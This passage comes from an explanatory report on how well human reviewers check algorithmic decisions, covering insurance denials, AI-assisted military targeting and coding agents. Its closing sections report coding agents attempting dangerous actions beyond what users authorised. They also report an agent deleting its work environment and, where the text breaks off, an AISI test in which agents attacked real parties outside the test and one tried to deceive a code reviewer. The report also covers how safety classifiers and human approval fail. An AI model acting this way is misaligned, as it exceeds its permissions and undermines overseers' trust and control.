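The two sides disagree about whether pressure for speed led to more denials. Day and another former medical director said denying was quicker because the nurse had already drafted the wording. Cigna replied that it would be "far quicker to approve all claims", since a denial requires a deeper review and a letter. The score doesn't show which side is right, because it counted approvals and denials alike. But a doctor had to find a mistake in a nurse's drafted denial to overturn it with good reason, while accepting it could take only a moment.

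### Costly disagreement and costly reading

NaviHealth and Cigna measured reviewers in ways that discouraged different parts of the job. NaviHealth set a target for agreement with its algorithm. Its case managers spoke to patients and often knew that someone wasn't ready to go home, but acting on that knowledge hurt their figures, and having more time would not have changed this.

Cigna's score measured throughput. Day faced no direct penalty for disagreeing with a nurse, but her score fell because she took the time to read and find out whether she should. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people move their effort away from whatever their employer doesn't measure. More time per case would have helped Day, but it wouldn't help a case manager who already knew that the algorithm was wrong.

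Reviewers can also face both pressures at once. The NaviHealth case manager whose caseload was 27 patients had 40 in one recent week, and told STAT it was impossible to process them all properly.

An agreement target also makes it harder to tell how well the algorithm works. If staff get patients out on the predicted day, the lengths of their stays will match the predictions and the algorithm will look accurate. Managers lose a warning sign too, because staff would normally depart from the algorithm more often if it started to fail.

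### Why appeals don't give the error rate

Appeal results are an uncertain guide to how often insurers are wrong, because most denials are never appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

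These figures are consistent with a very wide range of error rates. Suppose that exactly 12% appealed, that 80% of them won, and that every appeal reached the right answer. Then about 10% of all denials (0.12 × 0.8) were overturned and wrong, and the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Those with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would make denials look worse than they are. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, and many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

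The result of an appeal also doesn't reliably show whether the denial was right. An appeal may succeed because a doctor sends records that the insurer hadn't seen, and a justified appeal may fail. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg and faced a nursing-home bill of almost $40,000, lost her first two appeals against UnitedHealthcare before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her care in full.

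The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is based on how often denials are reversed on appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure is alleged "upon information and belief", and the source for the second covers a different type of insurance, Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. If both were correct, appeals would have shown only about 0.18% of denials to be wrong. Reversals are also weak evidence of how well the algorithm predicts the length of a stay, because an appeal decides whether the patient met Medicare's rules.

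A better method is to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this with denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's rules. That is far below 90%, but at the 2023 volume it would mean more than 400,000 wrongful denials a year. The sample covered many kinds of care and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of NaviHealth, so it can't give an error rate for nH Predict.

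Low appeal rates also hide errors from the insurer. A wrongful denial that nobody challenges looks the same in its records as a correct one, and it saves money. At NaviHealth, Lynch said, a supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often and asked whether she was finding out why. Another former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could begin another review. NaviHealth said that it asks about appeals to improve its service. It gave several reasons for repeated denials, including that an obstacle to going home, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, had been resolved, or that the company disagreed with the appeal decision. If managers judge staff by the number of appeals, staff can improve their figures by discouraging patients from appealing as well as by making better decisions.

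### Rules on who decides

American law required individual decisions before these reports appeared. In 1987, in *Fox v. Bowen*, a federal judge ruled that nursing-home patients were entitled to have their own need for therapy assessed, and that the government could not allow denials under unauthorised blanket rules.

In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that regulates Medicare Advantage, applied this principle to software. Since January 2024, insurers have had to base decisions on medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm that doesn't take them into account. CMS told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first. CMS can fine insurers or stop them from enrolling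 new members, but Ross and Herman report that the fines are usually trivial for an insurer and that enrolment bans are rare.

Some states have since regulated the reviewer's role more directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only doctors and other qualified professionals decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars AI tools from denying care on those grounds. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

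These rules would make it hard to defend signing 50 denials in ten seconds, but they do less to limit the pressure that performance measures put on reviewers. An insurer could have a clinician reassess every patient, as CMS requires, and still rank its case managers by how closely they follow the algorithm. A duty to review each case also doesn't specify how many minutes the insurer must allow.

### The lawsuits

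No court has yet decided whether the patients' allegations against either company are true. The Hospitalist reported that members of Cigna health plans sued in California in 2023, arguing that PxDx denies them the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In an April *Minute Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to ask to represent all affected members as a class, and Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request. Rucker and Armstrong report that a congressional committee and the Department of Labor also opened inquiries into PxDx.

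The UnitedHealth case began in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit". Humana, which faces a similar suit, calls the allegations false in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) and denies using nH Predict to make adverse decisions.

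In February 2025 the judge let the breach of contract claims in the UnitedHealth case go ahead but ruled that the Medicare Act barred others (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The plaintiffs rely on plan documents which stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The court will therefore have to consider what the clinicians did as well as whether a clinician signed the decision.

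According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a March 2026 court order requires UnitedHealth to hand over its documents about nH Predict, along with performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. This may provide better evidence than the press has had. The records could show whether case managers who missed the target lost money or their jobs, and whether the physicians above them had their own targets.

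In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and asked both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines.

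## Military targeting: approving machine-suggested targets in seconds

Armies have even more reason than insurers to make sure that someone examines what a machine suggests, because an air strike can't be reversed, while a patient can appeal an insurer's decision. Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran describe staff who had very little time to do this. The evidence is weaker than for insurers, because most of it comes from anonymous sources and neither military has opened its records to outsiders.

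### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system of the same name that the Israeli army used to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets told Abraham that Lavender was meant to mark everyone suspected of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes, according to +972 Magazine.

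According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave people a score from 1 to 100. Someone using such a system has to set the minimum score that makes a person a target. Lowering the threshold produces more targets, but more of them are likely to be wrong.

The army wanted more targets, and one officer described constant pressure to supply them. Abraham also quotes a 2021 book on humans and AI, published under a pen name, and identifies its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding new targets and approving them, and a commander who sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to speed it up.

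The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had picked someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, one said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

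The Israeli military, the IDF, denies this. It told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. IDF directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and any further restrictions in the directives. The military must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike. The IDF did not say how long these steps take or how often staff complete them.

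The disagreement is partly about what the rules require and partly about what people did. An army can require analysts to check every target while its officers skip the check, just as surgical teams in Copenhagen skipped steps that their records showed as complete. But the IDF also denies that Lavender did what the officers described, and those two accounts can't both be right. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test them without access to the systems. RUSI still concludes from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

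### Checking only whether the target is male

If the officers' account is accurate, this was a clear case of checklist compliance. The officer was supposed to judge whether someone was a lawful target, which the IDF describes as a member of an organised armed group or a person taking a direct part in hostilities. Instead, the officer checked only whether the person was male. This could catch some errors, because the armed groups presumably had few women in them, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But a man who shared a militant's name would pass as easily as the militant.

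The reported figures give a rough idea of how little a check of the target's sex could achieve. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. Suppose that one in ten of those were women, a proportion invented for illustration. A reviewer who made no mistakes would catch 370 errors and miss 3,330, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Whatever the true proportion of women, the check could not catch any man Lavender had wrongly marked.

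At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts could complete in just under five weeks. A more careful review would therefore have been possible for a large army, but it would have needed many more analysts or a slower supply of targets.

### Maven and the first day in Iran

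American forces used AI on a larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. They relied on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

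Sources disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI. Some of that speed protected American crews, who learned of threats sooner. Another commander said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three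 seconds.

Reviewing AI outputs quickly is more dangerous when they are military targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says staff have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The number of targets struck, like an insurer's count of completed cases, measures throughput and rises whether or not the decisions were right.

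### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

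Outdated entries in US databases listed the compound as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps military site. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently divided the school from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. Summarising a Bloomberg investigation, Torpey (2026) notes in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

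An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the target database, and the note never reached the people who planned the strike. They may have missed other chances to find the mistake, though. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. US forces also have an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

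Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff trusted the system too much and expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the officials are right, this was an omission error.

The military had also cut staff who might have noticed the school. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff in recent years, and that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.

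### Blaming the software or the people

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the information in Maven. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said the features had already found some.

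Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who compile target lists long before a war. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology.

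These accounts are compatible with the later reports of reliance on Maven. The school was on a target list because people created the wrong record and failed to correct it. Reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody caught the mistake before the strike. Removing Maven would not correct the record, and an army that corrected it but still trusted Maven to find contradictions could miss the next mistake.

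The new features may help, but they could also encourage the expectation that caused trouble before. Staff who know that Maven checks for inconsistencies have more reason to check less carefully themselves when it flags none. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That would probably have exposed the school in Minab, but it wouldn't expose a school missing from public maps.

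### The Pentagon inquiry

The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

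The Pentagon had not released the review by 26 November. Until it does, the public has to rely on officials who have seen parts of the review, some of whom may want to shift the blame towards the software or away from it. Palantir also has an obvious interest in where the blame falls.

The UN mission concluded in its published report that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. The US Defense Department declined to comment on the report.

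### What time per decision can show

A twenty-second review is much longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors averaged per case, but it is still too short to read the intelligence on a person and judge whether they belong to an armed group. A quick final look might be reasonable if analysts had already verified every name, as the IDF says its rules require. The officers' account is damning mainly because they said the army required no thorough check of Lavender's choices.

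For Iran, there is no public figure for the time per decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the strikes, not of the reviews. If 50 people were on duty around the clock, each target could get 72 minutes of one person's time. Many targets had been on lists for years, and Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally look at them again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

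More time doesn't guarantee a better review. The military had years to discover the school in Minab. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the outdated record would still have approved the strike. Checking a recent satellite image for a few minutes might have stopped it.

Neither military has published how many wrong targets its reviewers rejected or approved, so the catch rate is unknown in both wars. The public is more likely to hear about a school that missiles destroyed than one that a reviewer took off the list. Many of the wrong targets that reviewers approve may never come to light unless someone investigates who died. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

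Haste and false assumptions also kill civilians when no AI is involved. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The crew was within range of enemy aircraft and believed it had little time. The school in Minab, by contrast, was a fixed target, and the United States and Israel had chosen the date of the attack. Lewis says that unchallenged false assumptions have often led to civilian deaths, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make such errors happen faster.

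## Software developers approving what coding agents do

Software developers leave a record of nearly everything they approve, whereas armies keep the results of their reviews secret. Anthropic has also measured in an experiment how often people stop a dangerous command from a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a programming task.

Developers can check an agent at two points. While it is working, the agent may ask permission to run a command, such as one that deletes files, and the developer approves or rejects it. When it has finished, the agent can submit its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project. Another developer can then read the changes, ask for improvements, and merge or reject them.

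A command takes effect immediately, so an agent may have deleted a database before anyone reads its code. Finished code usually does no harm until somebody merges and runs it, which gives the reviewer more time.

### Approving single commands

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

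An approval rate alone can't show whether developers check the commands they approve. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, two of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those two and approve 99.8%. Developers who reject 3% turn down 30 commands, presumably often because they want the agent to do something else, and those 30 might not include the two dangerous ones.

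The comparison with plans is also weak. A developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. A single command is usually a small step in a task they have already agreed to, so there is less to object to. Still, the 39% shows that users do say no when they have a real choice, which is a reason to ask them about plans more than about commands.

Many users had opted out of much of the review, according to Anthropic's figures on their settings. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

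### A planted command

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

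Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the automated check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall catch rate. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a second layer of review may add less protection than its overall catch rate suggests.

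Testers also did worse as a session went on. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rejection rate stayed the same. Their vigilance seems to have declined even though, unlike Bainbridge's control-room operators, they had to respond to every prompt.

People who click through prompts quickly may see more of them, so some of the drop could be because the testers who reached 50 were hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random.

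Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has described a similar decline. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. A prompt to approve a harmless command is much like a false alarm because it also interrupts someone for nothing. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, which customers could use on a larger scale if people didn't have to approve each step.

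### How far the experiment applies to real users

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own systems, so a mistake would have no consequences for them. They may also have assumed that no command could do real damage. In Holstein and colleagues' model of effort, a person who faces no penalty has little reason to check. A developer who could lose a week's work would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

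But real users would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the automated check. That's quite possible for a careful user, but it seems unlikely for the average one, given how many users have switched the prompts off or written broad rules to avoid them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose how to run their sessions, and they may use manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on how readily the safety systems flagged each kind of session.

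Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, though that doesn't make them false. It was comparing its own product with habits it wanted customers to give up. It was also announcing that the automated check would become the default for most individual and small-team subscribers from 14 August 2026, and it wanted customers to be able to leave agents running for hours. Among business customers, users of the automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests.

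The experiment also gives no false alarm rate, and without one the 89% means little.

### What the automated check misses

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported error rates for an earlier version of auto mode's check. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

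The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had rejected the action or it was flagged afterwards. So some people reviewing their own agents had caught dangerous actions, perhaps including some that the automated check would have let through. The cases can't show how often people catch dangerous actions, since they exclude any that nobody noticed.

Anthropic could have reduced the check's misses by using only the first of its two stages, a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking. By itself, the filter missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage, a slower review of whatever the filter blocked, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At an 8.5% false alarm rate, an agent that takes hundreds of actions would be wrongly blocked again and again, and users might well switch the check off.

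Anthropic hides the agent's explanations of its actions from the automated check so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that the check performed worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. The analysts who worked with a one-sided Claude Code did see its arguments, and most adopted them.

A developer who gets 100 prompts on each of 250 working days would face 25 dangerous commands a year if one command in 1,000 were dangerous (a proportion invented for illustration). At the testers' catch rate, the developer would miss about 22 of them. The automated check would miss about three at the rate in the August experiment, or four at the March rate. A careful developer who caught 95% would miss about one, but at 30 seconds per prompt would spend 50 minutes a day reading commands, nearly all of them harmless.

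In a March article, Anthropic conceded that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews each action. In August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on).

Claude Code still falls back on people, and goes back to asking the user if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Bainbridge criticised this arrangement in industrial plants. A developer who has not been asked to approve anything for two hours may have lost track of what the agent is doing. But a rare prompt may get more attention than the fiftieth in a row.

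### Who reviews the finished code

Coding agents can produce pull requests far faster than people can. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that within two months of its release, OpenAI's agent Codex had opened more than 400,000 of them on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code.

It is less clear whether each agent pull request is harder to review. Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger or smaller than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds statistically significant but negligible differences in the number of files changed, the number of comments and the time to merge. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that, in a different set of projects, agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's and attracted less discussion. But an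 analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at who does the reviewing. They examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. That sounds alarming, but many pull requests by people go unreviewed too. A fairer comparison covers only projects that had both kinds. The percentages in this table follow from Duma and colleagues' counts:

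| In projects with both kinds of pull request | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing about the same share of pull requests from agents as from other people. But 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. A developer who tells an agent to fix a failed test may have read the code closely or may only have seen that the test failed.

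Not all of the other comments are evidence of careful reading either, because Duma and colleagues count remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as human review. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody looked, since the developer who started the agent may have read every line without leaving a comment.

A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug and then approves its pull request is checking code that the agent wrote, but is also approving work that they commissioned. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

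### Whether reviewers get used to agents

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues also followed projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that developers merged had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests by people. Developers in these projects apparently merged agents' work unchecked at first, then started to review it as they would a colleague's.

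*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) suggests the opposite. It follows 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The typical pull request stayed the same size. In the same projects, approval rates for people's pull requests fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

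Both findings could be true, because more pull requests may now get a reviewer while each experienced reviewer objects less often. The study interprets the drop in objections as habituation, but the reviewers may have been right to object less. They may have learned which tasks suit an agent and how to write better instructions, in which case more of the code deserved approval. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that agents' pull requests might need less review over time because of this kind of learning.

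A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), weakens the case for habituation. Approvals again rose with experience, but only for about 65% of reviewers. The researchers also expected reviewers' comments to become more perfunctory, as they should if people were approving out of habit, but the evidence didn't support this.

*Habituation at the Gate* also found that reviews took about 3.5 times as long to arrive as they had earlier. This delay includes the time a pull request waits for someone to open it, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent more time reading. The study suggests that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each inspection. That explanation fits the shorter comments, but it is still a guess.

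To tell whether the reviewing got worse, researchers would need to know how many bugs the reviewers let through.

### Code that looks right

Developers have several explanations for why agents' code might be hard to review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues sorted 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review with a language model's help, and built a theory from the arguments they found. The theory describes what people in the industry believe, and some of the posts came from companies that sell coding tools.

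Box-ticking most often starts with the quantity of code. When reviewers have more to read in the same time, they skim. Long hours of reviewing also make them less willing to do it well, especially if they would rather be writing code.

Another explanation is that agents' code looks polished. A reviewer who sees messy code from a colleague expects mistakes and looks for them, but an agent can make a serious mistake in code that is tidy and follows every convention. Sceptical reviewers may catch more of these mistakes, as the sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment did, but they may also work more slowly.

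Reviewers also struggle to learn what the code was meant to do. They can ask a colleague why he or she wrote it, but when an agent wrote it, they may have to work out the purpose from the code itself, and then they have nothing independent to compare the code with.

These problems could make themselves worse. Developers learn how a program works partly by reviewing changes to it, so if they skim this month's changes, they will understand the program less well when they review next month's. They may also become worse at judging code in general as they write less of it. Both effects are plausible hypotheses, but the theory includes no test of them.

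Having AI review the code might relieve the pressure. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that certain ways of involving AI agents in review were associated with shorter delays in some groups of projects, while reliance on AI was associated with longer delays in others. In the material that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues collected, some developers said that AI reviewers catch real defects, while others said that they mostly catch matters of style and raise false alarms.

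Many open-source projects allow AI contributions if the contributor discloses the use of AI and a person takes responsibility for the work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that projects with such policies have more disclosure and more extensive review, though maintainers who care about review may be more likely to adopt a policy in the first place.

### Targets for using AI

Management pressure accounts for some of the extra code. Amazon set a target of 80% weekly use for its coding agent, Kiro, and closely monitored usage, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tech Edition's *Amazon AI tool linked to reported 13-hour AWS outage*.

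This target encourages developers to produce code with AI but doesn't give reviewers more time. If developers submit 25% more pull requests, as users of Anthropic's automated check did, and reviewers' total time stays the same, each pull request gets 20% less of it. Unlike NaviHealth's target, which penalised case managers for departing from the algorithm, this one doesn't directly penalise reviewers for rejecting an agent's code. An engineer could presumably use Kiro every week and still throw away half of what it wrote.

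An output target would put more pressure on reviewers. When managers count merged pull requests, engineers have a reason to approve each other's quickly, because every delay lowers someone's count.

AI let Amazon engineers ship more code, which created problems in the usual process for reviewing software, according to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report on internal documents.

### What Amazon required after its outages

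In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about this and other outages, and reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that the note described a "trend of incidents" and mentioned AI-assisted changes among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in it that junior and mid-level engineers needed sign-off from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes.

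Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The newspaper based its account on a document, so a senior manager apparently did write down such a rule, but whether it ever took effect is disputed.

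The evidence for a broader measure is better. Internal Amazon documents described a temporary policy of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives its length as 90 days. The policy reportedly required two people to review each change, apparently whether or not AI had helped write it. Amazon's denial concerns rules for engineers using AI tools, so it doesn't contradict this.

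Limiting the extra review to critical systems makes sense. If senior engineers had to approve every AI-assisted change in a company where most engineers use AI, they could get so many that they signed off on them without reading them, like the doctors at Cigna. Amazon had also cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

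The role of AI in the outages is disputed too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell's note initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

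Even on Amazon's account, this was a commission error. Reviewing AI-written code more strictly wouldn't necessarily have prevented it, because the mistake was in the advice, and someone would have had to check the wiki page to catch it.

In an earlier disruption, in December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud computing division let the agent Kiro make changes directly, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. According to the Financial Times, this interrupted a tool for calculating customers' costs for 13 hours. GeekWire reports that Amazon attributed the disruption to a user misconfiguring access controls. If so, correctly set permissions could have blocked the deletion even if no engineer was paying attention.

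### A malicious contribution that reviewers stopped

In July 2026, code review withstood an agent's attempt to deceive the reviewer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. It had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test.

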